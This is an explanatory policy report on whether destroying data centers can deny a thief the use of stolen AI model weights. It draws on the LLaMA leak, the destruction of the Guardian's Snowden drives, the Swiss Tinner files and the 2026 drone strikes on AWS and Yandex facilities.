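# Whether destroying compute can deny a capability once model weights have been stolen and copied

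## What a thief of model weights holds and what a strike can reach

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a set of files. A rival state that copied the files of a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, would have the model itself. The state that lost it might then consider a kinetic strike, a physical attack with missiles, bombs or drones, on the data centers where the thief runs the copy. A strike can wreck chips and buildings but may still leave the thief with the model. How much capability it removes depends on what the files contain and what else the thief needs in order to use them.

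### Weights, training and inference

Nearly all current general-purpose AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the strength of the connection that carried it, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. These connection strengths are the model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

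Training sets a model's weights. The model processes an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage in which developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs. A second stage, post-training, refines the result for particular uses with much less computing and much more human labor. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

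Running a trained model is a far smaller job than training it. During this process, called inference, the weights stay fixed and the computer multiplies them with the user's input to produce an answer. RAND estimated in 2024 that generating a thousand tokens (about 750 words) cost less than half a cent. That figure would underestimate the cost of the hardest tasks on the newest models, many of which now write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer and so use more computing each time. Even so, the developer pays for training once, and anyone who holds the weights can use them indefinitely.

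A copy of the weights works as well as the original, because a computer can duplicate the numbers exactly, and the same numbers in the same network perform the same calculation. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which is the capacity of a single home computer drive. The developer still has its own files after a theft, so it may not notice that a copy was taken.

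In a letter to AI developers published in April 2026 (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), a group of US senators compared stealing weights to stealing a finished product rather than a blueprint. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, goes further and treats access to the weights as "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". This is true of using the model, but it overstates how much the weights help in building the next one.

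### What else the thief needs, and what the files lack

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two other things, compute for inference and the model's architecture. Compute means the chips and the servers and data centers that hold them. The architecture is the plan of layers and connections that the weights fit into. It is hard to keep secret because many employees must know it, and one engineer could steal it by memorizing it. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

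To run the weights, a thief must also write or adapt code that loads them, spreads them over many chips and feeds them requests. Meta publishes such code with its Llama models, so a competent team would not start from nothing. The chips need electricity, cooling and skilled staff to keep them working. A state with its own AI industry already has all of this, though often in fixed places that an attacker can find. The thief may also want the software around the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that joins models to a chat interface, web access and other tools. A thief who wants the model to carry out long tasks on its own would have to rebuild some of that software.

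How much hardware is enough depends on the purpose. Banerjee, in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a set of notes that he himself labels hasty, argues that a state such as Russia could not profit by selling public access to a stolen model, since it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. He allows an exception for a model that its developer had not yet released and that offered the best performance for its price. But an intelligence service that wanted a few hundred copies at work on a closed network would have no prices to match. (The hardware that a large model needs is a subject of its own.)

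The stolen files do not contain the training data, the training code or the record of experiments, many of them failures, from which the developer's researchers learned what works. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show what is possible with the weights alone. Most of their developers withhold the data and training code, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Users still run the models, retrain them for new tasks and remove their safeguards, but they cannot repeat the original training run. A thief would be in much the same position with a stronger model, and according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026) could distribute an unrestricted version at scale.

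The thief also does not get the developer's next model, so the stolen copy's lead over other models is temporary. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than one year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that gap holds, a strike that delays the thief by eight months removes most of the advantage, because by then a model nearly as good may be free to download. This argument does not apply to a capability that is dangerous in absolute terms, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, which does harm whether or not anyone else has caught up.

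### Four things a strike might aim at

An attacker who tries to destroy the copies must destroy all of them, because the thief can make more from a single surviving drive. Suppose the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each copy, and that the chances are independent. The chance of destroying all of them is about 35 percent with ten copies and 12 percent with twenty. Ninety percent is a high estimate for a drive in a safe, and the attacker will not know whether there are ten copies or two hundred. Bengio and colleagues conclude that once developers have published a model, there is no way to roll back all existing copies. A government that steals a model would probably hold fewer copies than the public holds of a published one, but it would hide them deliberately.

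The equipment that runs the model is an easier target than the weights because it is large, hot and power-hungry. A strike that destroys nine tenths of a state's accelerators cuts the number of copies that can work at once, but the thief can still run the model and will presumably reserve the remaining capacity for the most valuable tasks. The effect therefore depends on how much inference the thief can still do and how long reconstitution (rebuilding or replacing what the strike destroyed) takes.

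Extension means using the stolen model to build a better one. The thief can train it further or use it for AI research that helps design its successor. Large training runs need many chips working together for weeks or months, so they are easier to interrupt than inference, which separate sites can run independently. Post-training needs less compute, and a thief can do some of it on modest equipment. Engineers also save the partly trained weights at intervals, so a strike in the middle of a run may destroy the machines but lose only the progress since the last save, if the saved weights are stored elsewhere.

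A strike can also target the thief's will. A government that could still use the model might decide that doing so is not worth the damage, and stop, bargain, or refrain from stealing the next one. An attacker with this aim chooses data centers because they are expensive and their owners value them, and could equally choose a target unrelated to AI. Success depends on what a few officials conclude, which satellite photographs of the damage cannot show.

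### Denial, punishment and compellence

Strategists had terms for these differences long before model weights could be stolen. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, distinguished denial from punishment in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), which he wrote with the Soviet threat to Western Europe in mind. In his account, a would-be attacker weighs the value of the prize, the chance of winning it and the likely losses. Denial lowers the chance of winning, for example with troops who can hold a border, while punishment raises the likely losses, for example with bombers that can destroy the attacker's cities even if its army takes the territory it wanted.

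Denial is taking away an opponent's ability to do something, or threatening to make the attempt fail. A bollard in front of a garage denies drivers the parking space. Punishment is making an opponent worse off for an act, whether or not the opponent keeps what the act gained. A parking ticket is punishment because the driver pays a fine but has already used the space.

Compellence is the use of threats or force to make an opponent do something, or undo something already done. The American economist Thomas Schelling coined the word in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A wheel clamp compels, since it stays on the car until the owner pays. Schelling noted that a compellent threat needs a deadline, unlike a deterrent threat, which can wait for as long as the other side stays put. He also noted that the opponent must believe the pressure will end once he complies.

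Stolen weights fit this last requirement badly. Returning the files doesn't show that the thief has given up the weights, because the thief may have kept other copies, and a thief who does delete every copy can't prove it. The victim could therefore hardly know when to stop the pressure. A demand is more likely to work if outsiders can check compliance, for instance a demand that the thief shut down a named data center or admit inspectors.

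Denial can mean either a threat made before a theft or the removal of a capability afterward. A threat such as "If you steal our model, you will never be able to run it" is meant to influence the thief's decision to steal, and it works best if nobody has to carry it out. Removal doesn't depend on any decision by the thief, and it succeeds only to the extent that the capability is gone. Snyder reserved the term "defense" for what a state does to limit its losses once deterrence has failed, and Schelling used "brute force" for a state taking what it wants without waiting for the other side to yield it.

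A threat to bomb data centers is a threat of denial only if the bombing would leave the thief unable to use the model. If the thief expects a copy of the weights to survive in a safe and new chips to arrive within the year, he will treat the threat as one of punishment and weigh the expected damage against the value of the model.

The effects of a strike can be sorted by asking which would remain if the target government did not mind losing money, buildings or prestige. The strike denies whatever it would still prevent that government from doing. Any effect that would disappear works through the government's will, and so belongs to punishment or, if the attacker attached a demand, to compellence. Most real strikes have effects of both kinds. The same raid may deny a thief large training runs for two years, barely reduce a small secret program that uses the model, and inflict heavy losses.

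### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND wrote in 2024 that a leading model had "irreversibly leaked" in one known case, and arguably two. Its notes point to models from Meta and Mistral. In both cases the company had already shared the files with selected outsiders, and neither involved a state breaking in to take a closed frontier model.

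Since then there have been many warnings but no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. CNN (2026) reported in September that Google's threat analysts had seen hackers target proprietary AI models and source code. At the end of that month Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to reach their weights. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of her Reuters story on the letters, Alper wrote that few cases of weight theft are known, a looser statement than Bengio's. In December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, and so remained exposed to state-backed hackers. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters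 could not verify the claim, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a victim may never notice a copy, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

Much of what officials and companies called theft in 2026 was distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed illicit distillation among the abuses the company had disrupted. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed at least seven Chinese laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba alone. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale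 AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that American security agencies had warned about six China-based firms. In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

These campaigns did not require anyone to copy a weight file. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* reports that OpenAI linked a similar operation to the Chinese company Moonshot AI and said the operators had neither broken its encryption nor compromised a database. The student model has its own weights and imitates the teacher without duplicating it. Distillation also needs continued access to the teacher, so the victim can slow it down by closing accounts. A thief who steals the weights themselves needs only one successful copy, and nothing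 the victim later does to its own servers affects that copy.

From here on, suppose a thief holds a complete, working copy of the model, with all the weights in readable form, the architecture, and the code to run them. This assumption favors the thief. Half the files, or encrypted files without the key, would be of little use, and *AI Security Priorities* discusses hardware-enforced protection of weights that might leave a real thief with no more than that.

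## Three sets of copied files that could not be recalled

A government that knew who had its stolen weights would first want to get the files back or have them destroyed. Nobody has publicly tried this with the weights of a frontier model, but companies and governments have tried it with other files. Meta tried to stop the spread of a language model, the British government made a newspaper destroy its copy of the Snowden documents, and Switzerland destroyed nuclear weapon designs that its police had seized. Copies survived each time, for different reasons.

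### The LLaMA weights

Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023, sending the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to the weights. CyberScoop dated the post to a Friday, which makes it 3 March. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) put it on Thursday evening, Indian time, and reported that it offered the versions with seven billion and 65 billion weights. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

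The link was a torrent. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to switch off. Someone filed a public request on Meta's code page asking the company to add the link. The developer shawwn (2023) told The Verge on 6 March that he had downloaded the models from Facebook, not 4chan, so within days people were getting the files by at least two routes.

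Meta sent takedown requests under American copyright law against repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Such a request can make a website remove a page, but it has no effect on copies people have already saved, and people with the torrent link did not need GitHub. The requests made the weights a little harder to find but did not reduce the number of people who had them.

Outsiders had the model running almost at once. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) reproduced a 4 March post by a user who had loaded the smallest version into about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, an amount available on the largest gaming cards of the time. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which ran the same version on a MacBook. The program rounded each weight to four bits, a quarter of its original size, which shrank the model from about 14 gigabytes to roughly four.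 Hobbyists soon had it producing text on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that cost less than $100, although each word took several seconds.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, took only a few days more. On 13 March a Stanford group announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest model that followed instructions. The group reported spending under $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 training examples and under $100 to rent eight accelerators for three hours. It withheld the tuned weights while it consulted Meta, but other programmers repeated the tuning from the published recipe within days. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article, pointed out that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright. Copyright would deter a foreign intelligence service even less. In July Meta published a successor, Llama 2, for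 anyone to download, which left little reason to recall the first model.

The LLaMA leak shows how fast a model can spread and how little it can cost to use, but it is a poor guide to how a state would behave. The leaker wanted everyone to have the files, whereas a state would want to keep them from its rivals. Each extra copy gives a defector or foreign spy another chance to get one.

### The Guardian's laptops

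The British government had far fewer copies to deal with in 2013. That June, the Guardian began publishing stories from secret files that Edward Snowden, a former contractor to American intelligence, had copied and given to journalists. Jeremy Heywood, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, told the paper's editor, Alan Rusbridger, to stop, adding, "We can do this nicely or we can go to law" (Poynter, *Watch The Guardian destroy hard drives with Snowden files*, 2014). Rusbridger had told officials that other copies existed abroad. The Register (2013) quoted him as saying he also explained to "the man from Whitehall" that the Guardian did not have to report from London.

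On 20 July (IBTimes UK, *Guardian Releases Footage of Editors Destroying Edward Snowden Hard Drives*), Guardian staff used angle grinders and drills to destroy the computers in the basement of their London offices while two technicians from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, watched. Researchers who later examined the remains told The Washington Times (2015) that someone had removed every chip from the USB sticks and ground the parts almost to dust. They pointed out that even a laptop's trackpad contains a chip that could hide files.

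The machines were destroyed about as completely as they could be, but Rusbridger said copies of the same files remained intact in Brazil and the United States. In DW's *Muzzling the press*, he called the destruction a "peculiarly pointless piece of symbolism". The newspaper continued reporting the story from New York.

The Guardian and the government explained the destruction differently. Statewatch's *why the Guardian in London destroyed hard drives of leaked files* reports that the newspaper's editors said they had acted under a threat of legal action that could have stopped the reporting. Officials had said they would go to court to get the material, according to Silicon UK's *UK Government Smashed Guardian Drives In 'Symbolic' Bid To Stop Leaks*. The newspaper avoided that fight by giving up a copy it could spare. The government said it was protecting national security, and a spokesman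 for Nick Clegg, the deputy prime minister, said the data would be a serious threat if it fell into the wrong hands. Rusbridger mocked this reason, writing that the GCHQ men wanted to be sure the scrap held nothing for "passing Chinese agents".

The government wanted, at least in part, to stop the stories. One official had told Rusbridger, "You've had your debate. There's no need to write any more." Destroying the Guardian's copy of the files did not stop them, and officials had been told why it would fail. If the government also wanted to keep the files from foreign spies, the destruction helped, because it left one less place to steal them from. How much it helped depended on how well people in Brazil and the United States guarded their copies, which the government could not control.

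The Intercept (2015) wrote that GCHQ had forced the Guardian's journalists to destroy their copies in London. On that reading, the coercion succeeded, since the Guardian complied. But the demand covered only the London copies, and a thief with a spare set of weights elsewhere could comply just as easily.

### The Tinner family's weapon designs

The Swiss authorities were better placed than the British. They had the files in their own hands and wanted to be rid of them.

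Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, ran a smuggling network that sold nuclear technology to Libya. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco worked for the network. *Affaire Tinner* (2009), a report by the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the country's intelligence services, reconstructs the case. Police searched the family's home on 11 November 2004 and seized a large quantity of material. In spring 2006, experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found nuclear weapon designs in it, 200 to 220 pages according to witnesses. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that the designs were for smaller and more advanced warheads than the one whose design inspectors had found in Libya.

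By then several people had already handled the files. American officials told the Swiss that Khan had had the plans digitized and that the Tinners had brought copies into Switzerland. In June 2003 six American intelligence agents visited the family and copied all their electronic data, according to a 2007 letter from the Swiss justice minister. In August 2006 the acting attorney general warned the minister that family members might have hidden more copies, at home or abroad. That October a government working group found that the originals of the seized data were still at the Tinners' home, almost two years after the first search. Police went back on 27 October to collect them.

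On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet ordered officials to destroy everything seized from the Tinner family, including all copies. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* reports that President Pascal Couchepin announced this the following May and said the aim was to keep the documents from terrorists. The IAEA oversaw the destruction. Couchepin also said that Switzerland was not allowed to keep the documents, according to Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed*. Physics Today's *Swiss nuclear proliferation smuggling case had CIA link* (2008) summarizes a New York Times report in which former American officials said Washington had urged the destruction less to thwart terrorists than to hide the Tinners' work for the CIA.

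On 16 December 2008 a prosecutor came across a copy of the files, in 39 binders, in the archive of the federal prosecutor's own office. The binders included weapon designs. The delegation traced the copy's history in the Swiss Parliament's *Jahresbericht 2009 der Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen und der Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der eidgenössischen Räte* (2010). In 2006 the federal police had made a second set of the case file to save the prosecutors from copying it themselves. The prosecutors had no room for it, put it in the archive for the time being, and forgot it. The destruction team also missed copies that had gone to two federal courts with the family's appeals. The delegation blamed the head of the project, who had not systematically checked where officials had created, copied, passed on and stored the files.

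The binders held 103 pages of weapon designs, or 58 without duplicates. The justice ministry destroyed these too, but only after a court had convicted the family, as Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reported. The examining magistrate obtained copies of some of the files destroyed earlier but never recovered the others, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011). The earlier destruction therefore mainly denied evidence to the Swiss courts.

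The IAEA could not list everyone who had received the designs. Its 2008 report on the Libyan program, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, said the agency had worked out the likely origin and route of most of the weapon information in Libya's documents. The agency also found that members of Khan's network had possessed a substantial amount of information on making a weapon, some of it more recent than a related document in Iran. Much of the network's material was electronic, "enabling easier use and dissemination". A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received the designs, and asked how the authorities could recover them without knowing who had them. According to Crail, the same design reportedly turned up on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade* said the network had other, unidentified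 customers. The jailed Tinner brothers refused to tell investigators where the designs were.

A surviving weapon design is also less useful to its holder than surviving weights, which are the finished model, though they still need hardware to run. An IAEA expert who examined the 2008 find said the pages did not contain everything needed to build a weapon, and the builder would still have needed enriched uranium and precision workshops.

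### Why the holder cannot prove that no copy is left

The Swiss government wanted to destroy every copy, had legal power over the offices that held them, and brought in international inspectors to watch. Even so, if its officials had sworn in mid-2008 that no copies remained, they would have been sincerely mistaken. A government that wanted to keep a stolen model might swear the same thing knowing it was false.

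Inspectors can compare records of physical material with what remains. Libya had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate, so the IAEA could check for missing material by comparing the drums in storage with that figure. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so a similar count would not reveal the copy. Logs might show that someone had made a copy, but the holder keeps the logs. Cryptographers have designed tests that can prove a device's memory has been overwritten, but each test covers only the device being tested.

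The thief's odds improve with every place that holds a copy. If the attacker has the same independent chance *p* of destroying the copy in each of *n* places, at least one survives with a probability of 1 − *pⁿ*. With invented values of *p* the results are:

| Places with a copy | *p* = 70% | *p* = 90% | *p* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 10% |
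| 20 | over 99% | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | over 99% | over 99% | 39% |

If the copies are in ten places, an attacker who succeeds 99 times in 100 at each place still has about a one in ten chance of leaving a copy behind. To add a place, the thief needs a drive and a trustworthy custodian, while the attacker has to find it.

In practice the chances are not independent. One informant with a full list could expose every place at once, which would help the attacker. But one wrong assumption can also make a search miss several places. The Swiss team missed both the archive and the court files because nobody had traced where the paperwork went.

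The table also assumes that the attacker knows how many places there are. Suppose instead that the attacker has destroyed every copy it knows of and is searching for a hidden one. It began with even odds that one existed, and its search would find such a copy 60 percent of the time. In 100 such cases, 50 would have a hidden copy, and the search would miss 20 of them. A copy would therefore remain in 20 of the 70 cases where the search found nothing, or 29 percent. A second search, equally good and independent of the first, would lower the chance to 14 percent if it also found nothing, and a third to 6 percent. A real second search is likely to overlook what the first one did, so the chance would fall more slowly.

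A thief's promise that nothing is left hardly changes these numbers, because a thief with a hidden copy would say the same. Cooperation doesn't settle the matter either. Libya gave the IAEA unrestricted access, yet on many points the agency would write only that Libya's statements were "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it used when it had no credible evidence against a statement but lacked the information to confirm it.

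Destroying every known copy therefore takes the model away only if the attacker has good grounds to believe that no other exists. The attacker might have such grounds in two situations. The thief may not have had time to make a second copy, which is plausible for some hours after a theft, and destroying the only drive would then be final. Or the weights may be encrypted so that only particular chips can read them, in which case destroying those chips would make every copy useless. Neither applies to a thief who already has a readable copy and has had time to duplicate it.

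The IAEA was more confident about Libya's factories than about the missing designs. Its inspectors visited workshops and research institutes and judged that Libya could not design or make nuclear weapon components, whatever documents it had received. When model weights have been stolen, outsiders can still find and count the chips and the buildings that house them.

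## Drone strikes on data centers in the Gulf and Russia, 2026

Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked commercial data centers in 2026, and drones did much of the damage. They hit the kind of buildings in which a thief would run a stolen model, though none of them was trying to take one back. Two of the companies affected, Amazon and Yandex, have since described what they lost and what they recovered.

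### Amazon's sites in the Emirates and Bahrain

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centers into geographic regions and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers, separate enough from the other zones that a fire or power cut in one should not reach another. The zones in a region serve as backups for one another (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its Emirates region, which has three zones, in 2022.

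Some AWS services copy a customer's data across zones automatically. Others, such as the virtual disks attached to rented machines, keep the data in a single zone unless the customer makes a backup. Customers usually have to arrange and pay for a copy in another region.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. On the afternoon of 1 March, Gulf time, "objects" struck an AWS data center in the Emirates and started a fire, according to a company notice quoted by 404 Media. The fire department cut power to the building, including its generators, and AWS expected to need several hours to reconnect the zone.

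By late on 2 March, American time, AWS knew that the damage was much worse. In a statement reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), it reported that drones had directly struck two of its Emirati sites and that another had landed close to a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage in some places. Two of the three Emirati zones were badly impaired. The third ran normally, although some of its services depended on the other two.

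Before the buildings were repaired, AWS changed the software of its main storage service so that it could run on the equipment that still worked, and gave priority to the tools customers needed to copy their data out. It also advised customers to leave the region because the war was still going on.

The situation in Bahrain then worsened. On 1 April an Iranian strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, the telecommunications company that hosts AWS systems there, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, writes that a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. The trouble may have started earlier. On 26 March MongoDB, which runs databases for customers on AWS, warned that customers could no longer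 modify their databases in Bahrain (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026). By 1 April those databases had stopped, and their owners could neither move them nor restore them from backups.

AWS's estimates of repair time grew. On 2 March MongoDB passed on an AWS forecast of at least a day. On 30 April AWS expected repairs to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strike, AWS announced that it could not recover some of the data.

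In the Emirates, customers permanently lost any data they had stored only in the zone that burned first. The other two zones, including the one that had run normally in March, were also listed as affected, and AWS was still working on them, according to the copy of its notice in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. In Bahrain, AWS could not restore data held only in that region. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that copies in a second Bahraini zone did not help, because the damage spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS's multi-zone services can withstand. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that AWS had exhausted every option for recovering the data and would give its next update on the region in early 2027.

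AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. A firm with a second copy of its records in Frankfurt could rent machines there and carry on, but a firm whose only copy was in Bahrain had no data to load onto them. In the first days, MongoDB told customers that databases spread over several regions might see little or no effect. Some firms probably had a legal reason to keep all their data in one place, since certain countries and industries require companies to store records domestically.

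### From Kyiv to Sasovo

Russia attacked Ukrainian data centers for weeks before Ukraine hit Yandex. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), from the Russian technology news site CNews, lists the targets. In September Russian forces struck three sites belonging to De Novo, New-Telco and United DC. At the end of the month they hit the offices of the mobile operator Kyivstar, the Parkovy telecommunications center, and data centers of Vodafone and Omega Telecom in Kyiv. Several Ukrainian internet and hosting providers then had trouble serving their customers. In early October Russian forces hit a bank's data center in Kyiv.

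Ukrainian drones struck a Yandex data center in Sasovo, in Russia's Ryazan region, on the night of 7–8 October, causing a fire. Drones hit the company's site in Kaluga the next night and its site in Vladimir on the night of 10–11 October. Some accounts give the date each night began and others the date it ended. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine along with taxis, food delivery, payments, file storage and a cloud business, so an outage affects much of daily life.

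Yandex's data centers in Sasovo and Vladimir stopped completely, and the one in Kaluga lost several modules, according to Interfax's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 97% клиентских данных в Yandex Cloud*. The damage at Kaluga was still a large loss, because Yandex had once called the site its most powerful data center in Russia, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). Yandex had five or six data centers, depending on the count, so the drones hit at least half of them within four days.

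Yandex coped with the first strike fairly well. It moved work from Sasovo to other sites, although it limited customers' ability to create new machines. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet traffic, measured Yandex's connectivity at about 70 percent of normal. After the third strike, users of Yandex Pay could not check their balances, pay in shops or transfer money. The outages also affected firms that rented Yandex's machines, including the online marketplace Wildberries and the supermarket chains Pyaterochka and Magnit.

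Taxis, food delivery and car rental came back on 19 October, and Yandex Pay recovered its main functions by the end of the month, according to Expert's *«Яндекс» заявил о невозможности восстановить часть данных в Yandex Cloud*. In the meantime, some taxi drivers took orders by telephone and received addresses by text message. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) summarized a 2 December broadcast in which Yandex described the repairs. Engineers worked first on payments and transfers, then on credit products and transaction histories. They also opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which normally takes months.

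Yandex Disk, the consumer file storage service, kept copies of each file at more than one site and could deliver a file as long as one copy was reachable. Restoring the rest of the stored data took several weeks, because engineers had to rebuild the racks of drives and then piece together some damaged files from fragments. By 30 November they had restored access to 99.99 percent of the data, and the company said it had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost.

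Yandex Cloud, the business that rents out computers, did worse. On 10 November Yandex announced that it had recovered 97.16 percent of customers' data there and that the rest was permanently lost. It blamed critical damage to equipment and the lack of backups on its platform. Yandex said customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Before the strikes customers had to turn on backups themselves, but Yandex has since made them the default for new virtual machines.

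The company has an interest in blaming its customers, as Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* hints. But its explanation fits what happened on Disk and what AWS reported from the Gulf. In all these cases, owners recovered data stored in several places and permanently lost only data with a single copy or with copies in one damaged region. The 2.84 percent is a share of stored data, so it is a poor guide to the odds of losing any one file. If a file had no copy elsewhere, its odds depended on which room its drive was in.

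### Did the supercomputers survive?

The most important loss for AI would be Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses to train neural networks. Chervonenkis, the most powerful, ranked 19th in the world in 2021. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, and Galushkin was at Vladimir. All three use Nvidia A100 accelerators, which Russia cannot easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

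Four specialists told T-invariant, an independent Russian-language science outlet, that they were convinced Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Meduza (2026) republished the article on 15 October. The specialists reasoned that because Yandex cools its servers with outside air, which fans pull through filters and past the racks, a fire elsewhere in the building could send soot onto circuit boards that the flames never touched. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so it can short-circuit boards with closely spaced contacts and burn out the electronics. Combustion products can also corrode the connections. Liquid cooling would have offered better protection, but Yandex had begun to introduce it only that summer. T-invariant concluded that cleaning could take months and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages.

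Yandex gave a very different account on 26 October, saying that the drones had not damaged any of its three supercomputers and that it had moved them all to new sites. According to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026), the company said the machines would resume running its services and training language models "once brought back online". A source close to Yandex told Forbes Russia that the machines could be housed in different places because they were independent of one another, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026).

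Neither account is conclusive. T-invariant's specialists relied on the design of the cooling system and reports of fires. This evidence shows how the machines could have been ruined and makes damage likely, but it does not show what happened inside the halls. Yandex knew the state of its machines, but it also had customers and shareholders to reassure, and it said nothing about the machines until 18 days after the first strike. Two weeks after that statement, it admitted a permanent loss of customer data, which makes its account somewhat more credible. In mid-November, *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (Udinmwen, 2026) still described the supercomputers as damaged in its headline.

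In both accounts the machines were out of service, so the interruption lasted at least two to three weeks. NetBlocks' measurements and the failure of other companies' websites and shops independently confirm the broader disruption. Only Yandex's own statement supports the claim that the chips survived. If it is true, the strikes interrupted training and forced a move. If T-invariant was right, Russia lost chips that it will struggle to replace.

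Vedomosti lists the smart-home service built around Alice, Yandex's voice assistant, among the services that failed in October. *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Prime, reports that Yandex later declared all its services restored. Neither report shows whether the language models behind Alice kept running at other sites or went down for a while. The model weights most likely survived. Yandex did not mention a lost model when it announced its lost data, and on 26 October it was planning further training. If it had lost the weights of its main models, it would have had to retrain them on the same machines it was then moving, so the loss would have been hard to conceal for long.

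### What the attackers said they wanted

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the March strikes and gave Amazon's support for the US military as the reason (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). At the end of March the Guards named 18 companies as potential targets, and the second Bahrain strike came a day after they had threatened American technology firms (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Mehr News, an Iranian news agency, later argued in *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* that a data center whose computing power serves both the economy and military purposes no longer has the legal immunity of a civilian facility.

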